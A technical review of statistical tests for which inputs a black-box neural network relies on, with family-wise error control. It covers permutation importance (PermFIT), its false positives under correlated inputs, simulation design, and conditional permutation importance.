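# Testing which inputs a black-box model relies on while controlling the family-wise error rate

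## What is tested, which errors count, and how simulations measure them

Variable importance methods in statistics and machine learning measure which inputs a prediction depends on. This is hardest for models that nobody can read directly. A multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, passes its inputs through one or more layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Even a small one has thousands of weights, and no single weight shows whether an input matters. Analysts therefore treat the network as a black box. They disturb or remove an input and call it important if the prediction error rises. The error can also rise by chance, so a claim of importance needs a statistical test, and checking every input of a network with a hundred inputs takes a hundred tests. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of declaring at least one irrelevant input important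 across all the tests. Controlling the FWER means keeping it at or below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%.

### Use, association and added information

Suppose a hospital trains a perceptron to predict a disease score from two blood readings. The reading $x_1$ comes from an accurate assay and has mean 0 and variance 1. The reading $x_2$ comes from a cheaper machine and equals $x_1$ plus an error of variance 0.01. The disease score is $x_1$ plus unrelated noise of variance 1. The trained perceptron computes roughly $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$, which can easily happen when two inputs are nearly identical.

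This network uses $x_2$, since replacing a patient's $x_2$ with another patient's raises the mean squared error from about 1.00 to about 1.32. On its own, $x_2$ predicts the score almost as well as $x_1$ does. But it adds nothing for a doctor who already has $x_1$, because what remains of $x_2$ once $x_1$ is known is machine error unrelated to the patient. An auditor of this network needs to know whether it uses $x_2$, while a hospital deciding whether to keep the cheap machine needs to know whether $x_2$ adds information to $x_1$.

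An input can also be uninformative alone but informative in combination with another. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of two fair coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they agree. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. They conclude that no importance score can give information about more than one kind of association at a time.

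A model's use of an input is a fact about that one fitted model and can be an accident of fitting. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interactions on 7,000 simulated rows in which two near-identical inputs were unrelated to the outcome. The fitted model still contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which cancels on unshuffled rows but worsens the predictions when one of the two columns is shuffled. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows several classifiers that have low error on the same 300 points but rely on the same input to different degrees. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) warn in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* that an input of great predictive value may look unimportant because the chosen algorithm makes little use of it.

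In *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) add a target between the single model and the world. This target is the learner, meaning the training procedure together with the models it would produce on fresh samples of the same size. Most of the tests with a stated error guarantee use the network to draw conclusions about the world.

### The null hypothesis

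Added information is what a scientist usually wants to know about, for instance when deciding whether a measurement is worth taking on top of the others. As a null hypothesis for input $j$ it reads

$$H_j:\quad Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X_j \mid X_{-j},$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the inputs except number $j$. In words: among cases that agree on every other input, knowing $X_j$ does not change the distribution of the outcome. An input for which $H_j$ holds is a null input, and any other input is active. In the hospital example $x_2$ is null and $x_1$ is active, despite a correlation of 0.995 between them. Conditional importance is the matching quantity: how much an input improves prediction beyond what the other inputs already provide.

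An active input can have a conditional importance very close to zero. In a linear model with two inputs of correlation $\rho$, the conditional importance of each is proportional to $1-\rho^2$, as Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025) note in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*. At a correlation of 0.9, each input keeps 19% of the importance it would have if the two were uncorrelated, and at 0.99 it keeps about 2%.

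Ewald and colleagues seem to treat a small importance as zero in one of their examples. Their outcome is $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise, where $X_4$ is a noisy copy of $X_3$, and they list $X_5$ as the only input that adds information given the rest. But by their equations, $X_4$ also adds some information, because $X_3$ does not determine it exactly. For a perfect predictor, the conditional importance of $X_4$ is about one hundredth that of $X_5$, so it would hardly be visible in a bar chart. With enough data, a good test would correctly reject $H_4$.

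$H_j$ concerns the whole distribution of the outcome, but most tests measure only prediction error. If an input changes the spread of the outcome but not its average, the best predictor under squared error does not use it, so its importance score is zero even though the input is active. Tests can therefore miss active inputs, but this mismatch does not cause false rejections. Rejecting $H_j$ is also not a causal finding, and Burk and colleagues stress that an importance score does not imply that changing the input would change the outcome.

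### Errors in one test and errors in a batch

A test computes a p-value for each input and rejects $H_j$, declaring input $j$ important, when the p-value is at or below a threshold. The type-I error rate is the probability that a single test rejects for a null input. Power is the probability that it rejects for an active one. A p-value is valid if, for a null input, it is at or below any threshold $t$ with probability at most $t$. Calibration is the agreement between a test's nominal error rate and its observed error rate on null inputs. If the nominal rate is 5%, a test that rejects for 12% of null inputs produces more false findings than intended, while a test that rejects for 0.1% is safe but probably misses inputs it could have found.

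When many inputs are tested, controlling the error rate of each test separately can still leave a high chance of at least one false claim. Paillard and colleagues simulate a design with 124 inputs, of which 5 are active and 119 are null. If the tests are independent and each has a type-I error rate of exactly 5%, the chance of no false claims among the null inputs is $0.95^{119}$, or about 0.2%, so the chance of at least one is about 99.8%. The expected number of false claims is about six, which is more than the number of active inputs.

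The Bonferroni correction tests each of $p$ inputs at level $\alpha/p$ instead of $\alpha$. Write $N$ for the set of null inputs and $P_j$ for the p-value of input $j$. The proof that this controls the FWER takes two lines:

$$\Pr\left(P_j \le \alpha/p \text{ for some } j \in N\right) \;\le\; \sum_{j \in N} \Pr\left(P_j \le \alpha/p\right)$$

$$\le\; |N|\,\alpha/p \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The first line follows from the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. The second line holds because each p-value is valid. The tests need not be independent, which matters because correlated inputs tend to give correlated p-values. The sum includes only the true nulls, as *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (2026) emphasises, so the bound is slightly below the nominal level when some inputs are active. With 124 inputs, the threshold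 is 0.05/124, or about 0.000403, and 119 null inputs give a bound of 4.8%.

The Bonferroni correction reduces power. For a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic, an estimated importance must be at least 3.35 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.64 for a single test at 5%. An active input whose true importance equals three standard errors passes the 5% threshold 91% of the time and the Bonferroni threshold 36% of the time. Holm's stepwise version and corrections based on the largest statistic in the batch can recover some of the lost power. The proof also requires p-values that are valid at 0.0004, and an approximation that works well at 5% may be poor that far into the tail.

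Bonferroni controls the FWER whichever inputs are null. The standard name for this is strong control (*Multiple testing*, 2026), while weak control covers only the case in which every null hypothesis is true. The difference is large in practice, as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure illustrates. It targets the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all claims. Burk and colleagues consider the false discovery rate often sufficient for exploration and the FWER more suitable for confirmatory work.

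When every input is null, every claim is false, so the false discovery rate equals the FWER. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore has weak control of the FWER, but it does not have strong control, as *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) explains. The procedure compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $k\alpha/p$. If the 5 active inputs in the example all have p-values near zero, the smallest null p-value ranks sixth, so its threshold is 6 × 0.05/124, or 0.0024, compared with 0.0004 under Bonferroni. With independent tests, at least one of the 119 null inputs is falsely declared active about 25% of the time.

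### Scoring on rows the network has not seen

All these tests start from prediction errors, and their results depend heavily on whether those errors come from the training rows or from fresh ones. A flexible model partly fits the noise in its training rows, and any extra input, relevant or not, lets it fit more. In ordinary linear regression on $n$ rows, for example, adding one column of pure noise never raises the training error, and on average lowers the mean squared error by $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. On fresh rows the same column makes predictions slightly worse. An analyst who compares errors on the training rows will therefore find that every null input seems to help. A perceptron can fit far more noise. With 124 inputs and one layer of 100 hidden units it has 12,601 weights, and Paillard and colleagues train a network of that size on at most 400 rows.

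Holding back half of the data for scoring solves the problem but wastes rows. Cross-fitting avoids most of the waste. Following Williamson and colleagues, the analyst

1. divides the rows at random into $K$ folds of about equal size;
2. sets one fold aside and trains the model on the other $K-1$;
3. computes the importance score on the fold set aside;
4. repeats this for every fold and averages the $K$ scores.

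Every row is used for both training and scoring, but no model is scored on rows it was trained on. Williamson and colleagues recommend this procedure whenever the predictions come from machine learning. Without it, their large-sample theory requires a limit on the complexity of the fitted models, which neural networks are likely to exceed. With ten folds, any two of the ten models share eight ninths of their training rows, so the ten scores are not independent, and a p-value that treats them as independent may be wrong.

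### Building data with a known answer

On real data, nobody knows which inputs are null, so nobody can count a test's false claims. In a simulation, the researcher specifies the process that generates the data and therefore knows which inputs are active. The researcher then runs the test on many artificial data sets and counts how often it errs. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, treat such a study as an experiment, in which researchers should justify the design and report the sampling error.

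A simulation starts by generating the inputs, and the most important choice is how they are correlated. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, draw 300 rows of 100 normally distributed inputs in ten blocks. Any two inputs in the same block have the same correlation, set to 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Paillard and colleagues draw 400 rows of 124 inputs in five blocks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Within a block, correlation follows an autoregressive pattern, so inputs $k$ places apart have correlation $\rho^k$. At $\rho = 0.9$, immediate neighbours are nearly interchangeable, but inputs ten places apart have a correlation of only 0.35.

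Next comes the outcome. In the linear version Paillard and colleagues make 5 or 10 inputs active, with coefficients of −2, −1, 1 or 2. The nonlinear version, which both groups use, has five active inputs:

$$y = x_a + 2\log\left(1 + 2x_b^2 + (x_c+1)^2\right) + x_d x_e + \text{noise}.$$

The product $x_d x_e$ is meant to make simple methods fail. When the five inputs are independent of one another, neither $x_d$ nor $x_e$ is correlated with the outcome, so a model has to learn their interaction to detect them.

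Noise sets the difficulty. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the size of the predictable part of the outcome relative to the size of the noise, and Paillard and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert y^* \rVert^2}{\sigma_N^2 \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2},$$

where $y^*$ is the outcome without noise, $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma_N$ scales it. At an SNR of 2, a perfect model of an outcome with mean zero explains two thirds of its variance. The formula as printed does not subtract the mean of $y^*$. The nonlinear outcome has a mean well above zero, so unless the code centres it, part of its nominal signal is a constant that no input helps to predict, and the task is harder than the number suggests.

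### Ranking is not testing

Benchmarks of this kind usually report a ranking score alongside the error rates. The AUC for support recovery is the probability that a randomly chosen active input ranks above a randomly chosen null input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only the ranking, not the choice of cut-off for claiming that an input is active. Tripling every test statistic leaves the AUC unchanged but can increase the number of false claims at a fixed cut-off. Even with a high AUC, it may be impossible to select any active input without making a false claim. For example, 5 active and 119 null inputs form 595 active-null pairs. If one null input ranks above all five active inputs and every other pair is ordered correctly, the AUC is 590/595, or about 0.99, but any cut-off that selects an active input also selects that null input.

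Chamma and colleagues tested a neural network's inputs with plain shuffling and with a conditional form of shuffling. The two methods had virtually identical AUC, but as the correlation rose, only plain shuffling's type-I error rate climbed above the 5% target.

Power depends on the threshold, so a reported power figure has to include it. In the supplement to *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, power is the average share of active inputs with a p-value below 0.05, without correction for the number of inputs. A procedure that controls the FWER would find fewer. In the same supplement, plain shuffling makes more detections at high correlation, but a test that rejects too readily will do that even if it distinguishes active from inactive inputs poorly. In *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues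 (2024) sensibly recommend comparing power only among tests with acceptable type-I error rates.

Simulations should measure false claims in data where some inputs are active, because strong control must hold there and because active inputs can give rise to false claims. In the hospital example, the network relies on $x_2$ only because $x_1$ is active and training spread the weight over both columns. This can't happen in a simulation where nothing predicts the outcome, so a faulty test may pass it. The all-null case should still be simulated separately, because Williamson and colleagues' argument for a valid test excludes it. A network may then settle on a nearly constant prediction, with every importance score close to zero and a standard error that is hard to trust.

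### How much 100 repetitions can show

Both groups repeat each simulation 100 times and estimate the FWER as the fraction of repetitions in which the test rejects at least one null input. If this happens in 5 repetitions, the estimate is 5%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If it happens in 10, the interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, which still includes the nominal 5%. So 100 repetitions can reveal a true FWER of 30% but are too few to distinguish 4% from 8%.

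The standard error of a rate $r$ estimated from $R$ repetitions is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/R}$, which is 2.2 percentage points at $r = 0.05$ and $R = 100$. Reducing it to half a point takes 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005², or 1,900 repetitions. Morris and colleagues do the same calculation for the coverage of 95% confidence intervals. Running 1,900 repetitions takes a lot of computation when a neural network must be trained on every fold of every data set, which is probably why simulations often stop at 100.

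Researchers in other fields run more repetitions but are no more careful about stating the uncertainty. Siepe and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies in psychology journals and found a median of 900 repetitions. Only 8% justified the number, and 77% did not report the uncertainty in their results.

Simulations estimate average type-I error rates more precisely than family-wise ones, because each repetition in Chamma and colleagues' design with 100 inputs contributes 95 null inputs, though correlated inputs count for less than 95 independent ones. This extra precision applies at the 5% threshold but is not guaranteed at the 0.0004 threshold that Bonferroni uses. Comparisons between two tests are also more precise when both run on the same simulated data sets, as Morris and colleagues advise, because random variation in the data then affects both tests similarly.

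## PermFIT: testing an input by shuffling its values

One of the oldest ways to score an input of a black-box model is to shuffle its values across the rows of the data and measure how much worse the model predicts. Leo Breiman introduced this method, called permutation importance, in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models*, Mi, Zou and colleagues (2021) turned it into a significance test for any model, called PermFIT. They wanted to find disease markers among proteins and gut bacteria, and they thought existing permutation methods either lacked p-values or gave invalid ones. PermFIT also takes little computation, because the analyst never has to retrain the model without an input.

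### The test step by step

For a continuous outcome and $N$ rows, the analyst

1. cross-fits the model, so that each fold $k$ has a model $\hat\mu_k$ trained on the other folds;
2. shuffles column $j$ within fold $k$ and leaves every other column alone;
3. computes, for each row $i$ in the fold, the rise in squared error
$$d_{ij} = \left(Y_i - \hat\mu_k(X_i^{(j)})\right)^2 - \left(Y_i - \hat\mu_k(X_i)\right)^2,$$
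where $X_i^{(j)}$ is row $i$ with the shuffled value of input $j$;
4. pools the rows of all folds and takes the mean $\hat M_j$ and the variance $s_j^2$ of the $N$ values $d_{ij}$;
5. computes
$$z_j = \frac{\hat M_j}{s_j/\sqrt{N}}$$
and reads a one-sided p-value from the standard normal distribution.

For a yes/no outcome, a difference in log-likelihood (the deviance, up to a factor of two) replaces the squared error. If the model gives a "yes" the probability $q_i$ before shuffling and $q_i'$ after, then $d_{ij} = Y_i\log(q_i/q_i') + (1-Y_i)\log\left((1-q_i)/(1-q_i')\right)$. The value of $d_{ij}$ is positive when shuffling lowers the probability the model gives to the observed outcome.

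The methods section of Mi and colleagues gives the estimated variance of $\hat M_j$ as $s_j^2$, but it should be $s_j^2/N$. A few lines earlier, they correctly divide the variance of a single row by $N$. Without that division, $z_j$ would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt N$ and the test would almost never reject a null input. In their simulations it rejects about 5% of null inputs when the inputs are independent, so the software presumably divides by $N$. Zou, Xenakis and colleagues (2025) repeat the undivided formula in *A deep learning feature importance test framework for integrating informative high-dimensional biomarkers*.

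The quantity that PermFIT is meant to estimate is

$$M_j = E\left[\left(\mu(X) - \mu(X^{(j)})\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the true average outcome given the inputs. In a linear model this equals $2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, with $\beta_j$ the coefficient of input $j$. If input $j$ is null and no input is an exact function of the others, $\mu$ does not depend on $X_j$ and $M_j$ is zero. In fact, with the true $\mu$ in place of the fitted model, every single $d_{ij}$ of a null input would be exactly zero. Whatever score a null input gets in practice therefore comes entirely from errors in the fitted model, and whether PermFIT is valid depends on how those errors behave.

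### What the original simulation found

Mi and colleagues simulated 100 inputs in ten correlated blocks and the nonlinear outcome from the previous section, with noise of variance 1. Chamma and colleagues later reused this design. Each of the first five blocks contains one active input. $X_1$ enters the outcome linearly, $X_{11}$ and $X_{21}$ through the logarithm, and $X_{31}$ and $X_{41}$ as a product. Mi and colleagues ran each setting 100 times with three learners: an ensemble of up to 100 neural networks with four hidden layers each, a random forest, and a support vector machine, which predicts from a row's similarity to training rows. For speed or simplicity, they trained on 80% of the rows and scored the other 20% instead of cross-fitting, so the simulation gives no error rates for the five-fold version they used on patient data.

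Of the 95 null inputs, 45 share a block with an active input. The table gives the percentage of these 45 that PermFIT declared important at a p-value cutoff of 0.05.

| Correlation | Network, 1,000 rows | Network, 5,000 rows | Forest, 1,000 rows | Forest, 5,000 rows | Support vector machine, 1,000 rows | Support vector machine, 5,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
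| 0.2 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 33.8 | 15.9 | 35.2 |
| 0.8 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 31.6 | 75.3 | 27.7 | 68.2 |

With independent inputs, the test was well calibrated for all three learners. The network's false positive rate was nearly double the nominal 5% at a correlation of 0.5 and about four times the nominal rate at 0.8. Using five times as much data did not lower the network's rate, and it more than doubled the rates of the other two learners at the highest correlation. These differences are too large to be explained by sampling error, even with only 100 repetitions.

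False claims are less frequent among the 50 null inputs in blocks without an active input, but their rate can still exceed 5%. At a correlation of 0.8, the network's rate for these inputs is 9.7% with 1,000 rows and 9.2% with 5,000. The support vector machine's rate rises from 10.5% to 34.8%, while the forest's stays below 5%. Across both groups of null inputs, the network with 1,000 rows makes about 13 false claims per data set on average, compared with five active inputs. Mi and colleagues do not report the FWER, and a Bonferroni correction could not guarantee control of it here because the p-values are not valid.

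These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that PermFIT "yields valid statistical inference". Only the row for zero correlation supports that claim. For correlated inputs, the paper mostly compares PermFIT with Breiman's original importance scores for forests, which flag 88.3% of the same null inputs at a correlation of 0.8 and 1,000 rows. PermFIT flags far fewer, but that does not make it a valid test. In the same table, the holdout randomization test, which resamples an input from a model based on the other inputs, has false-positive rates of 7.2% and 5.7% for the network.

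The application to kidney cancer, with 366 patients and 118 proteins, also cannot show whether PermFIT avoids selecting null inputs that closely track active ones. No proteins were known to be null, so the researchers judged the selections by prediction accuracy, which rose from 0.694 to 0.732 for the forest when they kept only the inputs PermFIT selected. But keeping a null input of this kind may do little harm to prediction, so better accuracy is weak evidence that PermFIT avoids selecting them.

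Small samples also reduce the test's power. With 300 rows of independent inputs, 60 of them used for scoring, the network detects $X_1$ in 98% of repetitions but the two interacting inputs in only 54% and 46%. The true importance $M_j$ is 2 for all three, so the difference comes from how hard the interaction is to learn. The forest detects each interacting input 9% of the time, barely more often than it would flag a null input. With 500 rows and 200 inputs, the network detects the two interacting inputs in 83% and 89% of repetitions.

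All these figures use the uncorrected 5% cutoff. If the test statistic is normal with variance 1, a Bonferroni correction for 100 inputs would reduce a power of 54% to about 6%. With a correlation of 0.8 and 300 rows, the network's power for the interacting inputs is higher, at 62% and 63%, but its false positive rate among null inputs in the active blocks is 16.4%.

### Why a null input gets a positive score

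Mi and colleagues argued that the score of a null input tends to zero as the data grow, because the fitted model approaches the true one. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma and colleagues use a linear model to show that this argument fails when the training set is fixed and only the number of scoring rows $n$ grows.

Let the true function be $\mu(x) = x^\top w$ and the fitted one $\hat\mu(x) = x^\top\hat w$, with all inputs centred at zero. Input $j$ is null, so $w_j = 0$, but the fitted weight $\hat w_j$ is usually not exactly zero. Write $x'_{ij}$ for the shuffled value in row $i$. The difference of two squares factorises, and the score becomes

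$$\hat M_j = \frac{2\hat w_j}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_{ij} - x'_{ij})\left(x_{i,-j}^\top(w_{-j} - \hat w_{-j}) + \varepsilon_i\right).$$

A further term, proportional to $\sum_i (x_{ij}^2 - x_{ij}'^2)$, drops out because shuffling only reorders the values of a column. Most of what remains averages out as $n$ grows. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ has nothing to do with $x_{ij}$ or $x'_{ij}$, and the shuffled values have nothing to do with the other inputs in their new rows. The original values $x_{ij}$, however, do correlate with the other inputs. If $x_j = x_{-j}^\top u + \delta$, with $\delta$ independent of the other inputs, then

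$$\hat M_j \;\to\; 2\hat w_j\, u^\top \Sigma_{-j}\,(w_{-j} - \hat w_{-j}),$$

where $\Sigma_{-j}$ is the covariance matrix of the other inputs. The limit is zero if the null input is uncorrelated with the others ($u = 0$), if the model ignores it, or if the model has the other weights exactly right. Otherwise it is generally not zero.

In the hospital example from the previous section, the network gives the null reading $x_2$ a weight of 0.4 and reduces the weight on $x_1$ by the same amount. Here $u = 1$ and $\Sigma_{-j} = 1$, so the limit is 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32, which matches the rise in error given there. The standard deviation of a single $d_{ij}$ is about 1.22. PermFIT's $z$ for the null input is therefore about 2.6 with 100 scoring rows and 8.3 with 1,000, so adding scoring rows strengthens the evidence for the wrong conclusion.

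The limit can also be negative, and the test then rejects too rarely. Training makes a positive limit more likely. When a model's weight on an active input is reduced, the error is smallest if the missing weight moves to a correlated input, so $\hat w_j$ and the missing weight tend to have the same sign.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, find that in linear regression the shuffle score depends only on an input's coefficient and variance, however strongly the inputs correlate. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but they assume that the fitted coefficients equal the true ones. They expect estimation errors to matter little because these raise the prediction error both before and after shuffling. This seems reasonable for an active input with a large coefficient. But a null input's true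 coefficient is zero, so its score comes entirely from the estimation errors they leave out.

### Why more training data may not help

In Mi and colleagues' simulation, the number of training rows grows along with the number of scoring rows instead of staying fixed. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, argue that a reasonable model gradually stops relying on null inputs as its training set grows, so their shuffle scores go to zero. They checked this with an outcome equal to $X_1^2$ plus noise and a null input $X_2$ whose correlation with $X_1$ went up to 0.9. With 800 training rows, the scores of $X_2$ were close to zero for most standard learners that could fit the curve, though support vector regression and nearest-neighbour prediction still relied on $X_2$ slightly at the highest correlation. They still advise against plain shuffling with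 finite samples and note that it loses control of the type-I error when correlation is high.

A score can go to zero without the test becoming valid, because the standard error goes to zero as well. Ordinary least squares shows this clearly. Let $R^2$ be the share of the null input's variance that the other inputs predict, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With many more rows than inputs, the expected score of the null input is about

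$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

This is positive and inversely proportional to the size of the training set. For an input with variance 1, the standard error is about $2\sqrt2\,\sigma|\hat w_j|/\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}$, and $\hat w_j$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{train}}}$. If the training and scoring sets grow by the same factor, the score and its standard error shrink by that factor, and the distribution of $z_j$ does not change.

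In a block of ten inputs with correlation 0.8, $R^2$ is 0.78. With an 80/20 split, the test then rejects about 14% of null inputs at the nominal 5% level, whether there are ten thousand rows or a million, and with or without an active input in the block. The neural network in the simulation behaves somewhat similarly. At a correlation of 0.8, its false positive rates are too high in both kinds of block and hardly change between 1,000 and 5,000 rows.

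Forests and support vector machines probably get worse with more data because their errors shrink more slowly than those of least squares, so the standard error falls faster than the score. Forests also keep using null inputs because each split uses only a random subset of the inputs. When an active input is not in the subset, a correlated null input may be the best substitute.

In their own simulations, Chamma and colleagues also found that PermFIT did not reliably hold its 5% level with neural networks. They used 50 inputs with a correlation of 0.8, varied the sample size from 100 to 1,000 rows, and generated the outcome in five different ways. PermFIT also failed to hold its level in a larger run with 10,000 rows.

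### Predictions where there are no data

Shuffling also creates rows unlike any in the model's training data, a problem the linear calculation leaves out. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. After shuffling, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

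Such rows can be common. In Mi and colleagues' design at a correlation of 0.8, predicting the tenth input in a block from the other nine leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.47. The tenth input is more than three of these standard deviations from its predicted value in about 0.3% of rows in the original data, and in about 29% after it is shuffled.

The model's predictions for these rows depend on the learner. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 rows in which the outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise and $x_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The data lie along the diagonal of a square, and two of its corners are almost empty. For a point in one of these corners, a tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf, which come from a nearby part of the diagonal. Depending on the splits, those rows are close to that point in $x_1$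 or in $x_2$. The forest's predictions in these corners therefore change with $x_2$, so shuffling $x_2$ raises the error even though the true outcome does not depend on it.

Neural networks have a different weakness. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data of this kind, the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal. Because the error is squared, a wrong prediction in either direction makes the shuffled input look more important.

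The same problem distorts the ranking of active inputs. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows of data with a linear outcome and ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Forests and networks ranked these two above three independent inputs with the same coefficient, and frequently above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. A fitted linear model ranked all ten correctly, because a straight line that fits the true relationship remains correct when extrapolated. Linear models avoid the extrapolation problem, but they still produce false positives through the sharing of weight described above. Shuffling only the part of an input that the others cannot predict is meant to deal with both problems.

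An analyst who wants to keep using PermFIT needs some assurance that the inputs are close to independent. Chamma and colleagues found that PermFIT held the 5% level on 671 real inputs from the UK Biobank, a large health study, with simulated outcomes for 8,357 people. Most of those inputs had low correlations with each other.

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a formal test for extrapolation in random forests. It adds an independent random input to the data and measures how far a row lies, on average, from the training rows that share its leaves. If shuffling an input increases this distance more than shuffling the random input does, the test flags that input's importance score as unreliable. With eight inputs and 500 rows, it clearly flagged two inputs with a correlation of 0.75 and did not flag the six independent ones. But it loses its ability to detect extrapolation as the number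 of inputs grows from 10 to 250, because all distances become similar. It also relies on the leaves of trees, which a neural network does not have.

PermFIT remains in use. Zou and colleagues, who include two of its original authors, apply it after screening thousands of biomarkers down to a manageable number. They simulate up to 10,000 inputs, all drawn independently, so their results cannot show how the procedure behaves when biomarkers are correlated.

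## Conditional permutation importance: shuffling only what the other inputs cannot predict

Under plain shuffling, a null input can look important because it shares information with active inputs. To keep that shared information intact, conditional permutation importance (CPI) splits each value of an input into a part that the other inputs predict and a remainder, and shuffles only the remainder. Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed the idea for random forests in 2008, shuffling an input within groups of similar rows that the forest's splits define. Chamma and colleagues, in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, built a version for any model and paired it with a neural network, a combination they call CPI-DNN.

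### The procedure

The analyst starts with a trained network $\hat\mu$ and $n$ rows that it has not seen. To test input $j$, the analyst

1. fits a second model, $\hat\nu_j$, that predicts input $j$ from all the other inputs;
2. computes the residual of each row, $r_{ij} = x_{ij} - \hat\nu_j(x_{i,-j})$;
3. shuffles the residuals across rows and adds them back to the predictions, so that row $i$ gets the new value $\tilde x_{ij} = \hat\nu_j(x_{i,-j}) + r_{\pi(i)j}$, where $\pi$ is the shuffle;
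4. runs the network on the altered rows and computes the rise in squared error, $d_{ij}$, for each row;
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 for $B$ shuffles and averages the $B$ values of $d_{ij}$ in each row;
6. divides the mean of these $n$ averages by its standard error and reads a one-sided p-value from the standard normal distribution.

The network needs no retraining. The only computation added to PermFIT is fitting, for each input tested, a model that predicts it from the other inputs. Chamma and colleagues use a random forest, which takes much less computation to fit than a network. Their written algorithm divides the mean by the standard deviation of the rows and omits the factor $\sqrt n$, the same error as in the PermFIT formula. Their software presumably includes the factor, since the p-values of null inputs are close to uniform in their simulations.

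In the hospital example, the network computes $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$, and the cheap machine's reading $x_2$ is null. Plain shuffling of $x_2$ raised the mean squared error by 0.32. CPI first predicts $x_2$ from $x_1$, which leaves only the cheap machine's measurement error as a residual. It then replaces each patient's $x_2$ with their own $x_1$ plus another patient's measurement error. The new value is as good a reading as the old one, so the expected rise in error is exactly zero, even though the network gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.4.

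This works for any network if the new values of input $j$ are drawn from its distribution given the other inputs. When input $j$ is null, the outcome is independent of it given the other inputs, so swapping the original value with the new one leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. A rise in error of any given size is therefore as likely as an equal fall.

### When shuffled residuals are a valid redraw

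A model that draws plausible values of one input given the others is a conditional sampler. Steps 1 to 3 are a simple one, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues worked out when it is correct. They assume that each input has the form

$$X_j = \nu_j(X_{-j}) + \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \text{ independent of } X_{-j},$$

where $\epsilon_j$ has mean zero. They call this additive innovation. It says that the other inputs may shift the centre of $X_j$ but not the spread or shape of its distribution around that centre. A residual from one row is then a legitimate residual for any other row. If $\hat\nu_j$ also approaches $\nu_j$ as the data grow, the distribution of the altered rows approaches the correct one.

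Jointly normal inputs always satisfy the assumption, and most simulations in this field use normal inputs, but *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) calls the assumption restrictive in general. *LUCID* (2026) gives a simple counterexample: $X_2$ is standard normal, and $X_1$, given $X_2 = x_2$, is normal with mean 0 and variance $x_2^2$. The best prediction of $X_1$ is zero in every row, so the residual is $X_1$ itself and CPI just shuffles $X_1$. A row with $x_2 = 0.1$, where $X_1$ should be close to zero, can receive a value of 2. For a model that outputs $x_1$, *LUCID* finds that the average score is still right and only the scores of individual rows are wrong.

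The average score can also be wrong for a null input. Suppose the outcome is $X_2^2$ plus noise, so $X_1$ is null, but a network has learned $0.8x_2^2 + 0.2x_1^2$. This is a natural mistake because $x_1^2$ tends to be large when $x_2^2$ is. The expected score for $X_1$ would be zero with a correct sampler, but it is 0.16 with shuffled residuals. More data for the regression in step 1 would not help, since the regression is already perfect.

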